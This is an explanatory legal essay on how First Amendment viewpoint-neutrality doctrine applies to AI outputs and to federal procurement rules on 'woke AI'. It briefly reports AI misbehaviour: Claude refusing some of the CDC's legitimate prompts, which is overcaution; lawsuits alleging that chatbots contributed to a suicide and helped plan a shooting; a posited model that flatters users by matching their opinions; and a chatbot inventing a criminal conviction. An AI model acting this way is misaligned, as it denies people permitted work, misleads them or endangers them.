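# First Amendment viewpoint neutrality and government rules on AI model outputs

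## What does the First Amendment forbid when the government dislikes a viewpoint?

Viewpoint neutrality is the American constitutional rule that government may not favour or penalise private speech because of the opinion it expresses. Courts derive it from the First Amendment, which forbids "abridging the freedom of speech". The rule binds every level of government, including Congress, federal agencies, states, cities and public universities, but not private companies. The maker of a chatbot may train it to lean left or right, or to avoid politics, and a user who dislikes the slant has no First Amendment claim against the company. People often assume otherwise, perhaps because users and politicians also ask companies for "neutrality". In Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck (2019), the Supreme Court held that a private nonprofit running public access television channels in Manhattan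 was not a government actor, so producers who objected to its programming choices could not invoke the First Amendment against it.

The constitutional question arises when a government passes a law about a model's answers, rejects a product because of them, or pressures the developer. The main precedents concern a student magazine, a rock band and a counsellor, and none involves computers.

Courts first ask what triggers a rule. A content-based rule applies to speech because of its subject, such as a town's ban on election posters on its lamp posts. If the town bars only posters that attack the mayor, the rule is viewpoint-based because it depends on the opinion expressed. Content-based rules generally face strict scrutiny, under which the government must prove that its restriction is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. This means the government needs a very weighty reason and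 can restrict no more speech than that reason requires. Laws seldom pass this test, but they nearly always survive the mildest one, rational-basis review, which requires only that a law be rationally related to a legitimate aim. The choice of test therefore often decides the case.

Courts are even less likely to uphold rules that target a viewpoint. In *Chiles v. Salazar*, which the Supreme Court decided on 31 March 2026, Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that governments must "nearly always" abstain from such rules. Justice Elena Kagan, concurring, gave two reasons: a law that burdens one side of an argument distorts the public debate through which people find out what is true, and it suggests that officials acted out of hostility to the message.

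### The student magazine

The leading case on public money is the Supreme Court's *Rosenberger v. University of Virginia* (1995). The university, a state institution, charged each full-time student $14 a semester and used the money to pay student groups' outside contractors. In the 1990–91 academic year it funded 118 groups, including 15 media groups. Ronald Rosenberger and other undergraduates had founded a magazine, *Wide Awake*, which covered racism, stress, eating disorders and music from a Christian perspective. The student council refused to pay the magazine's $5,862 printing bill because the fund's guidelines excluded any activity that "primarily promotes or manifests" a belief about a deity or an ultimate reality.

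The university argued that it had excluded religion as a subject without favoring any viewpoint on it. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for five justices, acknowledged that the distinction between subject and viewpoint "is not a precise one", but held that this rule discriminated by viewpoint. The fund would pay for other publications to write about racism or eating disorders but not for *Wide Awake* to do so, and the only difference was its religious standpoint.

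Justice David Souter, writing for the four dissenters, argued that the guideline favoured neither believers nor atheists because it excluded both. He also argued that paying for what he regarded as evangelism would breach the First Amendment's Establishment Clause, which bars government from establishing a religion. The federal appeals court had ruled for the university on a similar ground. Kennedy's majority found no such breach in a programme open to groups of every outlook, and it rejected the idea that silencing several voices leaves a debate balanced. Kennedy wrote that debates have more than two sides and that excluding several views on racism offends the First Amendment as much as excluding one.

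Souter's first point is stronger than that reply suggests. Whether the guideline excluded a subject or a viewpoint depends on how one describes the conversation. The university closed a topic if the conversation is about God, but silenced one approach to a topic if it is about racism. Any government defending a speech rule has an incentive to describe the conversation so that the rule seems to exclude only a subject. *Rosenberger* directs courts to look at what the excluded speaker was actually talking about.

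The university argued that funding differs from access to rooms because money is scarce. Kennedy answered that a government short of money must still ration it on some neutral principle. The holding does not apply when a university speaks for itself or pays others to convey a message it favours, and in those cases it may choose the message. But this university had spent its money to encourage a diversity of private views, and it had made every group sign an agreement stating that the university neither controlled the group nor was responsible for it.

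### The band's name

*Wide Awake* had a recognisable outlook for the university to exclude, but the rule in the Supreme Court's *Matal v. Tam* (2017) took no side on any issue. Simon Tam sang in a dance-rock band called The Slants, whose Asian-American members had adopted a slur to take away its force. He applied to register the name as a federal trademark, but the Patent and Trademark Office refused because the federal trademark statute barred marks that may "disparage" people, institutions, beliefs or national symbols. The band could still use the name, but it was denied the legal advantages of registration, including official evidence of ownership and, after five years, a mark that others could hardly contest.

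The government argued that the clause was even-handed because it applied to insults against Democrats and Republicans, capitalists and socialists. All eight justices who took part ruled against the government. Justice Samuel Alito agreed that the clause applied evenly but said this did not help the government, because "Giving offense is a viewpoint." Kennedy's test was whether, within the relevant subject, the government had singled out some messages for disfavour because of the views they express. Under the clause, an applicant could register a kind remark about a group but not a derogatory one. Kennedy observed that, by the government's logic, a law that let people praise public officials but not condemn them would count as neutral.

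The government also said that it was only predicting how an audience would react and was not hostile to the speaker. Kennedy called that the same hostility in another form, because officials were still deciding which messages were too offensive to register. This is a broad notion of viewpoint. After *Tam*, a legislature cannot make a speech restriction viewpoint-neutral merely by protecting every group from disparagement, even though a ban on insults that covers everyone looks at first more like a rule of manners than like taking sides.

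The justices disagreed about the reasoning. Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Clarence Thomas and Stephen Breyer, considered the government's other defences. The government argued that registration resembles a subsidy, which it may give to speech it likes. Alito replied that the earlier subsidy cases involved cash or its equivalent, whereas Tam had paid the office $275 to apply. Alito left open whether trademarks are commercial speech, which receives weaker protection, because the clause failed even the weaker test. He called it "a happy-talk clause" that was not narrowly drawn against discrimination, since it would have blocked a mark reading "Down with racists".

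Kennedy, joined by Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg, Sonia Sotomayor and Kagan, thought most of this unnecessary. They reasoned that viewpoint discrimination triggers heightened scrutiny even in commerce, and that the clause could not survive it. Thomas, writing separately, went further and would have applied strict scrutiny whenever the government restricts truthful speech, commercial or not, to suppress its ideas. The result was lopsided, but Alito's treatment of subsidies drew only four votes, so *Tam* has no majority opinion on how the viewpoint rule fits with the government's freedom to fund what it prefers.

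### Colorado's conversion therapy law

*Chiles* applied the rule to professional regulation, where states had long assumed they had more freedom to regulate. A 2019 Colorado law banned licensed counsellors from practising "conversion therapy" on minors, meaning any treatment that attempts to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. It expressly allowed counselling that offers acceptance and support, and help for someone undergoing gender transition. Violators could be fined, put on probation or lose their licence. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor who only talks with clients, challenged the law as it applied to her conversations, but not its ban on physical techniques. Two lower courts refused to block enforcement. They applied rational-basis review because they considered the law a regulation of professional conduct that affected speech only incidentally.

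The Supreme Court reversed, 8–1. Gorsuch reasoned that Chiles does nothing but speak, and that Colorado restricted what she could say to clients. He also reasoned that the law restricted only one side, because she could help a gay teenager accept his orientation but not help him try to change it. Calling her words "treatment" made no difference. California had once prosecuted a man for disturbing the peace when he had only worn a jacket with an obscenity about the draft on it, and the Court had treated that as a speech case too.

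Gorsuch left room for two narrow kinds of law that burden speech while regulating something else. The first restricts speech bound up with separately unlawful conduct, such as an offer to sell contraband. The second restricts conduct for reasons unrelated to any message, as when a ban on outdoor fires applies to a protester who burns a flag. Colorado's law fitted neither description. The history of medical regulation did not save it either, because licensing laws traditionally tested a practitioner's qualifications, informed-consent rules attach to physical procedures, and malpractice suits require proof of injury. Gorsuch also noted that in 1952 the American Psychiatric Association classed homosexuality as a mental disorder. On Colorado's theory, a state could then have punished counsellors for affirming gay clients.

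Kagan, joined by Sotomayor, agreed and called the case "textbook". She wrote that a law banning affirming therapy would also be unconstitutional. Her vote rested on the distinction between viewpoint and content. She wrote that a law regulating the content of counselling without choosing a side would pose a harder question, and might escape strict scrutiny if there was no realistic risk that officials were suppressing ideas.

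Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting alone, thought that line useless in medicine. She accepted that Colorado had taken a side, but argued that standards of care always do. No one would object, she reasoned, if a state required doctors to discourage smoking and forbade them to encourage it. She thought patients come for competent care, and that debate over what counts as competent belongs in journals and lectures, where Chiles remained free to make her case. Jackson wanted courts to ask whether a state is restricting speech only as part of regulating treatment, and to look harder at a rule that departs from medical consensus, since the state may want to silence someone.

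Her smoking example is difficult for the majority. Gorsuch's answer on malpractice covers advice that has injured a patient, but it leaves unclear what a licensing board may do about harmful advice before anyone is hurt. Kagan's middle category does not help much either, because a rule against encouraging smoking is viewpoint-based.

The ruling also did not strike down the law. The Court held that the lower courts had applied too weak a test and returned the case to them, and the Tenth Circuit's *Order and Judgment* (2026) sent it on to the district court on 27 May. NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies that sues to block state internet laws, reads the decision as ending what it calls the "labeling game", in which states rename speech as conduct. That reading is fair up to a point, but Gorsuch began from a human being talking, which he called perhaps the quintessential form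 of protected speech. Lawyers look more to Moody v. NetChoice (2024), a case about social media platforms, on the separate question of whether software output belongs in the same class.

### Where the rule stops, and where it reaches further

The largest exception is government speech, the government's own message. In *Tam*, Alito argued that government could not function if it had to be neutral about its own policies. He gave the example of the Second World War, when federal agencies printed millions of posters urging people to enlist and buy war bonds, and no one expected them to print posters urging the opposite. Kennedy wrote that the exception applies when the government itself is speaking or "recruiting others to communicate a message on its ...".

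Officials could censor private speech by labelling it as the government's own. To distinguish government speech from private speech, the Supreme Court in *Tam* considered whether governments have traditionally used the medium to speak, whether the public associates the message with the state, and how much control officials have over the wording. Federal beef advertisements counted as government speech in an earlier case because the agriculture secretary could edit or reject any of them. Texas's specialty licence plates also counted, though Alito said that decision probably marks the doctrine's outer limit. Trademarks met none of the three criteria. Alito wrote that if they were government speech, the government was "babbling prodigiously and incoherently", since the trademark office had registered both "Abolish Abortion" and "I Stand With Planned Parenthood".

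Some private speech gets little protection whatever its viewpoint. The standard examples are fraud, defamation, incitement and "fighting words" (face-to-face insults likely to provoke violence). The Supreme Court resists adding to this short list. In United States v. Alvarez (2012), it rejected the federal government's argument that the power to restrict fraud and defamation extends to false statements in general. Falsehood alone does not put speech outside the First Amendment, which matters for any law that would require a speaker, or a machine, to be accurate. Courts also apply a less demanding standard to laws that require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information in their commercial speech.

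Even within unprotected categories of speech, the government may not discriminate by viewpoint. In R.A.V. v. St. Paul (1992), a teenager had burned a cross on a Black family's lawn, and the city charged him under an ordinance against symbols that arouse anger on the basis of race, colour, creed, religion or gender. The Court assumed that the ordinance reached only fighting words, which are unprotected, but struck it down because it punished only some of them, depending on the ideas they expressed. By the same reasoning, a state's power to outlaw defamation does not allow it to outlaw only defamation of the governing party.

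Officials also may not coerce a private business into censoring speech for them. In National Rifle Association v. Vullo (2024), the gun-rights group alleged that Maria Vullo, then New York's chief financial regulator, had offered to go easy on an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this conduct, if it occurred, violated the First Amendment. The case was at an early stage, so the Court did not decide whether the allegations were true. Officials may criticise a speaker as harshly as they like and urge companies to drop it, but they may not threaten companies with legal or regulatory punishment to make them do so. This applies even when officials threaten a company other than the speaker whose views they dislike.

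## Are a model's outputs protected speech, and whose?

A chatbot has no constitutional rights. If a state orders a company to change what its chatbot says about abortion, any First Amendment challenge must rest on the rights of a person or a company. Those rights could belong to the model's developer, the person who reads the answer, or the person who uses the model to write something. The Supreme Court has not ruled on any of these claims, though it came closest in a dispute over social media.

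### Texas's demand for neutral platforms

In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws to stop large platforms from suppressing posts. Florida barred them from removing or demoting a news organisation's posts because of their content, and from demoting posts by or about political candidates. Texas went further, barring platforms with more than 50 million monthly users from removing, demoting or otherwise disfavouring a post because of its viewpoint. Its solicitor general explained that a platform could delete every post about Al-Qaeda, but could not delete only those in favour of it. Both laws also required platforms to explain their removals to users.

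NetChoice and another trade association sued. The federal appeals court for Florida kept most of that state's law on hold, while the one for Texas ruled for the state, reasoning that content moderation is "not speech". In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), Justice Kagan wrote for the US Supreme Court's majority that the appeals court for Texas had misread the First Amendment. She relied on older cases holding that Florida could not force a newspaper to print a politician's reply to its criticism, and that Massachusetts could not force the organisers of a St Patrick's Day parade to admit a gay and lesbian group. In both cases a private party had assembled an expressive product, partly from other people's speech, and the state had tried to change what it included.

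Kagan thought Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage should be treated like the newspaper and the parade. Both companies have written standards describing what they do not want, and they enforce them. Facebook removed more than 25 million pieces of "hate speech content" in one quarter of 2021. It did not matter that the companies carry nearly everything else, since the parade organisers had also let in almost everyone. But a business that merely hosts other people's speech has no such First Amendment claim. The Court had earlier ruled against a shopping mall that wanted to keep out leafleters and law schools that wanted to keep out military recruiters, because neither was expressing anything of its own by letting them in.

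Texas said it was preventing "viewpoint discrimination". Kagan answered that the phrase describes what governments may not do, and that Texas was using it to stop private companies from choosing which views to convey. A state may try to expose citizens to many views, for instance through competition law, but it may not alter private speech to reach its own idea of balance. She found this aim invalid even under intermediate scrutiny, which is less demanding than strict scrutiny but still requires a substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing expression. Her reasoning would be a serious obstacle to any law requiring chatbots to be politically balanced, if their answers are somebody's expression.

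All nine justices agreed to send the cases back without striking down either law. NetChoice had challenged the laws in their entirety, but the lower courts had looked only at the main feeds, without considering how the laws affected services such as Gmail, Uber or direct messaging. Kagan's application of the principles to the Texas law is still the clearest guidance lower courts have, although only five justices, including Kagan, supported it, and Justice Alito, writing for himself and two others, thought it might well be superfluous.

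### The feed as a mirror

In a footnote, Kagan wrote that the majority was not dealing with feeds that respond "solely to how users act online" and apply no content standards of their own. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, expanded on this in a concurrence. If people decide to remove posts promoting a candidate, she wrote, the First Amendment protects that decision even when an algorithm deletes the posts. The answer might be different for an algorithm that simply shows each user what it predicts the user will like. Barrett also left open whether a human being has made an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell a language model to remove "hateful" content and leave the model to work out what is hateful. Alito had a related doubt, because even the engineers who build such systems may not understand why the systems make the decisions they do.

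A judge has since considered the question about feeds in a challenge to SB 976, a California law that bars platforms from showing minors feeds based on their personal data unless a parent consents. Meta, TikTok and Google argued that their feeds carry a message, roughly "we think you will find this interesting". In *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 5 August 2026), Judge Edward Davila disagreed and refused to block the law. The companies' systems estimate how likely a user is to like, comment on or finish a video, and combine these estimates to rank videos. A user gets cat videos because of what she has watched before, even if the company's executives have no opinion about cats. Davila called the result a "mirror" and contrasted it with the companies' community standards, which people wrote and which express moral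 judgments through rules such as YouTube's ban on content promoting voter suppression.

Employees had chosen to maximise engagement, but Davila did not consider that goal a message. He also rejected the claim that the law violated users' right to receive information, because minors could still search for any video. The ruling is preliminary, and he acknowledged that more evidence could change the outcome. Later in August he refused to block the law while the companies appeal, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026).

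Critics objected to the decision on behalf of both the platforms and their users. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), complained that courts have seized on a question Barrett raised without exploring it. Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, argued that the decision harms minors' ability to find lawful content efficiently as well as the companies' rights. Mackey (2026), in *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*, explained the argument of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the law violates teenagers' own rights. Another objection to Davila's distinction is that a magazine editor who prints whatever sells is still an editor. That editor has read the articles, however, and Davila relied heavily on the fact that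 nobody at the companies had judged the videos.

He located editorial judgment in deciding what fills the blank in "we think this is interesting". A developer would make that decision when it tells its model never to use a slur, but the decision would be left to the model when a user asks about something the developer's rules do not cover. On that view, the developer could defend its guardrails, but perhaps not most of what the model writes. A model that adjusts its opinions to please each user would be even closer to Davila's mirror.

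### The developer's speech

Developers have a better argument than that division suggests, because they influence much more than the guardrails. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, written for the think tank TechFreedom, argues that choosing training data is partly choosing what the model will say, since a model trained on a narrow range of opinion will tend to reproduce it. The company then sets training objectives and rewards some kinds of answer over others. When Google's image generator produced Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in early 2024, he argues, people blamed Google because they understood that it controlled the slant, and the company soon changed it. xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, has likewise claimed in litigation that building a model is expressive.

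Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, are sympathetic to the claim that a model's outputs are its developer's speech, but call the question "hard". They worry that the argument would protect too much, since a company's hiring also affects what it says and nobody thinks the First Amendment protects every hiring decision. A model also produces text that nobody at the company has written, seen or predicted. The law professor Dan Burk compares AI text to patterns in clouds, where people may find meaning that nobody put there. They think this goes too far the other way, because developers design models to produce text that people understand and train them to favour some kinds of content. They think the claim is strongest where a small group has carefully shaped a model to reflect its own opinions.

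Barthold replies that the law has never required a speaker to foresee every detail. Jackson Pollock did not know where each drop of paint would land, and no librarian knows every opinion on the shelves. He thinks it is enough that a human made some choice at some point in the process, if the final product is expressive. These examples support him less than they seem to, because Pollock could see the finished canvas before he exhibited it and human authors wrote the library's books, whereas a developer sees almost none of its model's answers before users do. The parade case is a better precedent for Barthold, because the organisers had protection without approving every banner, though they did know which groups were marching.

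### The reader's right and the writer's tool

Volokh and his co-authors think the listener's right is the strongest ground, because it does not depend on finding a speaker inside the company. Their best precedent is Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965). Congress had told the post office to hold back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Supreme Court struck the rule down because it burdened Americans who wanted to read the material, without considering whether the foreign sender had any rights. Courts also protect advertising and corporate speech partly for the sake of the audience. Similarly, a government ban on Machiavelli's works would violate the rights of living readers even if dead authors have no rights. Volokh and his co-authors argue that a law against AI output that criticises the government would keep citizens from arguments they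 might find persuasive, regardless of who or what wrote them.

Barthold cites Smith v. California (1959) against an argument a government might make, that readers are entitled only to whatever text remains after it has regulated the companies. In Smith, Los Angeles had punished a bookseller for stocking an obscene book. The Supreme Court reasoned that booksellers facing such liability would stock fewer books, including fewer lawful ones, which would burden the public as well as the sellers. An AI company facing penalties for certain answers would have the same incentive to limit what its model produces.

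Davila's treatment of listeners is only a limited warning for listeners' claims about chatbots, because he relied on the fact that SB 976 removed no video from any platform. An order to change a chatbot's answer would remove the original answer. A court could still say that the same facts are available in a library or on a website, but the plaintiff in *Lamont* won even though he could presumably have asked for his magazine by returning the card.

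Users may also claim the text as their own speech. Several federal appeals courts have held that people may film police officers in public, because recording gathers material for later speech. Volokh and his co-authors put AI programs in the same class as cameras. A user decides what to ask, much as a camera's owner decides where to point it. This argument works well for someone who has a model polish her speech to the city council, but less well for someone who types a five-word question and reads the reply. The second user has said nothing beyond the question, so she has a claim to the answer as a reader rather than as a speaker.

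### The case that nobody is speaking

Opponents say that all three claims wrongly assume a person is communicating. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argued in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that developers build models to output almost anything, including ideas the developers have never had or would reject. He wrote that a model's answer does not express its developer's thoughts, just as a child's remarks do not express her parents'. He also argued that the answer is not the user's speech, since asking a person a question does not make the reply the asker's speech. Salib accepted that the First Amendment gives some weaker protection to activities that help people speak and listen.

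*Intentionally Unintentional* (2025), by Atkinson, who teaches business law, and the AI researchers Hwang and Morrison, argues that users have at most a weak right to receive a model's output. The paper describes a model as a mathematical function that repeatedly predicts the next word fragment and has no intention to communicate. Without intention, they reason, there is no speaker and no speech. They add that no binding American precedent protects material made without significant, intentional human involvement. They cite a 1983 case in which a federal appeals court declined to consider whether a city had violated the free speech rights of Blackie, a cat that could supposedly talk.

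Appeals courts have treated source code as speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Atkinson and his co-authors accept those rulings but argue that they don't make a model's outputs speech, because a model is not made of code. One of the courts also applied only intermediate scrutiny, because the rule before it regulated what the code did.

The argument about listeners matters most because it would defeat the claim that Volokh and his co-authors consider strongest. It has some support in the precedents. A human wrote the propaganda in *Lamont*, and Machiavelli meant what he wrote, so neither example shows that readers have a right to text with no author. Volokh and his co-authors answer that the right rests on the communication's value to its reader, which can exist even if nobody is expressing anything through the program. Barthold agrees, and quotes the Supreme Court's description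 of facts as the starting point for much valuable speech. The cases do not settle the question, because text without an author hardly existed until recently.

If the opponents are right that answers are not speech and readers have no claim to them, however, a state could forbid chatbots to criticise the governor, and it is unclear what part of the First Amendment would stop it. *R.A.V.* might not prevent this, because it concerned viewpoint discrimination within unprotected speech, and on this theory there is no speech at all. Atkinson and colleagues see freer regulation as an advantage because it would let governments act against misinformation and other harms. But a government with the power to suppress false answers about vaccines could also suppress true answers about officials.

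They limit their claim to large general-purpose models, and they allow that an output may be speech when a developer directs the model to produce something particular, though an insignificant filter would not be enough. That concession matters more as developers write longer and more specific instructions about how their models should behave. Making models more capable would not by itself change the answer, because even a machine that clearly intended its words would have no constitutional rights, and a court would still have to attribute those words to a human or a company.

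### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In May 2025, a federal court in Florida considered whether a chatbot's output is speech, in a suit Megan Garcia brought after her teenage son died by suicide following long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. The company had asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the suit on First Amendment grounds. She refused, writing that she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. She wrote that the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) are speech. But she let the company invoke its users' right to receive information.

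Barthold traces Conway's doubts to Barrett's concurrence. In his reading, Conway turned a question about moderation tools into a requirement that a human make an expressive choice behind each output. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, filed a brief urging an immediate appeal. The parties settled in January 2026, before any higher court reviewed the order, which binds no other court. Conway had decided only that the company had not yet made its case.

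Suits against OpenAI could produce a fuller answer. One is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of a California teenager brought after his suicide. In another, a widow says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the Florida State University attack that killed her husband. She has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not shield the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

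Even if courts ruled that outputs are speech, AI companies could still be sued, because speakers of every kind can be liable for defamation and fraud. If a chatbot invents a criminal conviction for a named doctor, she can sue for defamation, although she may have trouble proving that anyone at the company was at fault. Barthold, who favours strong protection, accepts that some plaintiffs in the suicide cases might succeed if they can prove that a model actively facilitated a death.

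### One answer, three versions

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether her state's voter identification law is racist. The chatbot says yes, and the state orders the company to make it say no. If the answer is protected speech, the order is plain viewpoint discrimination and also compels speech. Who can object to the order depends on how the chatbot came to give that answer.

In the first version, the developer has written a rule telling the model to describe such laws as racist. The developer can object in its own name because it has decided what its product will say on a public question, much as a newspaper does in an editorial, and the software carries out that decision. Barrett thought the First Amendment protects this kind of algorithm. Even Atkinson and his co-authors might agree, because the developer directed a particular output. The user can also object, as a reader.

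Now suppose the developer has no rule about voting laws and never considered the question. The model's answer came from its training data and from general instructions to be helpful and honest. The company chose the data and the instructions but not this answer, so a judge who followed Davila or Conway might well find no expressive choice. The main defence would be the user's right to receive the answer. On the view of Atkinson and his co-authors, the user has little or no such claim, and the state may well win.

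In the third version, the user opposes the law and asks for a newspaper article calling it racist. She supplies the arguments, corrects two drafts and plans to publish under her own name. An order to reverse the conclusion would now interfere with what she is trying to say, and she could object as the author, regardless of how a court viewed the developer's rights. She is in much the same position as a politician who uses a speechwriter. Salib's comparison with asking someone a question does not fit her well, because she supplied the opinion before the model wrote anything.

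## May the federal government refuse to buy AI it considers biased?

Governments have much more freedom as customers than as regulators. A state that orders a company to reverse its chatbot's answer on voter identification laws is regulating what the company may offer the public, while a federal agency that buys a different chatbot because it dislikes that answer is choosing a product. President Donald Trump relied on the government's freedom as a customer in Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which he signed on 23 July 2025. The order limits which large language models federal agencies may buy.

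### What the order requires

Agencies may buy only models developed in accordance with two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate their responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

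The order treats DEI as a distorting influence and defines it broadly, to include suppressing facts about race or sex and manipulating how images represent them, but also "incorporation of concepts" such as critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. Trump cited an image generator that had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers; a model that would produce content celebrating the achievements of every race except white people; and another whose output stated that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

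According to the order, the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private ..." but has an obligation not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology.

Agencies must write the two principles into new contracts for language models and, where practicable, into existing ones. If a vendor breaks the terms and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system. Trump left the details to the White House Office of Management and Budget and told it to allow for technical limits, give vendors latitude and make exceptions "as appropriate" for national security systems. The office also had to decide which factors agencies should weigh before applying the principles to models they build themselves, or to AI other than language models.

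The budget office issued its guidance on 11 December 2025, three weeks late. It told agencies to obtain each vendor's acceptable use policy, documentation such as a model card (a summary of how a model was built and tested), instructions for users, and a way for users to report outputs that breach the principles. Agencies then had 90 days to adopt their own procedures.

Under the order, a vendor can meet part of the neutrality principle by disclosing its ideological judgments through its model's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation), specifications or test results. Agencies should avoid demanding the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A company that has told its model to describe systemic racism as real could publish that instruction and argue that users can readily see it. But the order also flatly requires models not to favour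 DEI, and disclosure does not obviously excuse a violation of that requirement.

A vendor that loses a contract cannot sue for breach of the order itself, because Trump included the usual clause that the order creates no enforceable rights. The vendor would need to rely on procurement law or the Constitution.

### Paying for speech

The Supreme Court has given governments wide freedom to decide what they pay for. In Rust v. Sullivan (1991), it upheld, 5–4, rules that barred federally funded family planning projects from counselling patients about abortion or referring them for one. Chief Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that the government had chosen to fund one activity and not another, and that clinics could still discuss abortion in a separate project paid for with other money. Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting, called the rules viewpoint-based suppression of speech by people who depended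 on federal funds.

Arts grants raised a similar problem in National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley (1998). Congress had told the endowment to consider "general standards of decency" and respect for Americans' diverse beliefs when judging applications. Four performance artists challenged the clause and lost 8–1. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor read it as advisory, and thought that choosing which art to fund unavoidably involved judgments of taste. She also thought vague criteria were less troubling when the government acts as a patron than when it punishes people. But she warned that the case would be different if officials used grants to penalise disfavoured viewpoints.

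The doctrine of unconstitutional conditions limits this freedom by barring the government from offering money on terms that make the recipient give up a constitutional right. Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International (2013) concerned a law that offered money to fight HIV and AIDS abroad only to organisations with a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some groups feared that such a policy would alienate the sex workers they were trying to help. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for a 6–2 majority, held that Congress could specify what its money paid for but could not use the money to control what recipients said outside the programme. Roberts admitted that the line is hard to draw, because a government can define a programme broadly enough to include almost any condition. Justice Antonin Scalia argued in dissent that a government may choose partners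 who share its aims.

Contractors have a related protection for their own speech. Keen Umbehr, who hauled rubbish for a Kansas county, often criticised its commissioners, and they ended his contract. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a government may not end a contract in retaliation for such criticism unless its interests as a customer outweigh the contractor's interest in speaking. The test came from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), in which a school board had dismissed a teacher for writing to a newspaper about its spending. Under this *Pickering* balance, a county could presumably drop a haulier whose public insults made it impossible for staff to work with him. The Court did not decide whether a bidder with no existing government business has the same protection.

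### Does the order take sides?

Stanford law professor Mark Lemley, who is one of Volokh's co-authors, Democratic Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts, and several civil liberties groups object that the order takes sides while demanding neutrality. The text supports them, because Trump named five concepts associated with the left and none associated with the right. A model that denied the existence of systemic racism might breach the truth-seeking principle, but the order doesn't identify that denial as an ideology. If Congress imposed the same rule on every chatbot sold in America, *Tam* and *Chiles* would make it very hard to defend.

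The two principles can also conflict. Suppose an official at the Department of Labor asks a model whether unconscious bias affects hiring. A truthful answer would describe the experiments and the disputes about them. The vendor cannot tell from the order whether describing some of the evidence as persuasive counts as "scientific inquiry" or the "incorporation" of a forbidden concept. Because the vendor may have to pay to remove the system, it has a reason to make the model's answers less complete.

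The administration's defence is that it is buying AI, not regulating it. An agency that buys a model for its staff is buying a tool for its own work, and nobody is entitled to a federal contract. If the agency uses the model to write to the public, the text is government speech, which need not be neutral. This defence is strong for the model the government actually uses. *Rosenberger* does not defeat it, because the university there was funding students' own speech, not buying a tool for itself. Proving that the order favours one side would therefore not be enough to strike it down. Trump could probably have dropped the word "neutrality" and told agencies to buy models that reflect his administration's views.

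The harder question is whether the order also affects models sold to other customers. It covers how a model was "developed", and a company may sell the same underlying model to agencies and the public. If the vendor can adjust a government version through a system prompt or extra training, the vendor resembles the clinics in *Rust*, which could speak freely in a separate project. If compliance required the company to retrain the model it sells to the public, the government would be using its purchases to change private speech, and *Alliance for Open Society* would be the better precedent.

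Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has supplied a separate line called Claude Gov to national security users since March 2025. Civilian agencies do not always buy such versions. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial Claude in 2025, and it refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic worked with the government on a fix. A court would need to know how much a separate version costs and whether the agency would accept it. The disclosure option also helps the government's case, because publishing an instruction is much less of a burden than deleting it.

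### Anthropic v. Department of War

Those details about Anthropic come from its litigation with the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense. The dispute concerned limits on how the military could use Claude and the company's public criticism of the government, not opinions in Claude's outputs. The case matters for the woke-AI order because two courts had to decide when the government's refusal to do business with a company becomes a punishment for speech.

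In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave it three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February.

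The next day Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. Only the federal appeals court in Washington can review designations under one of them, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

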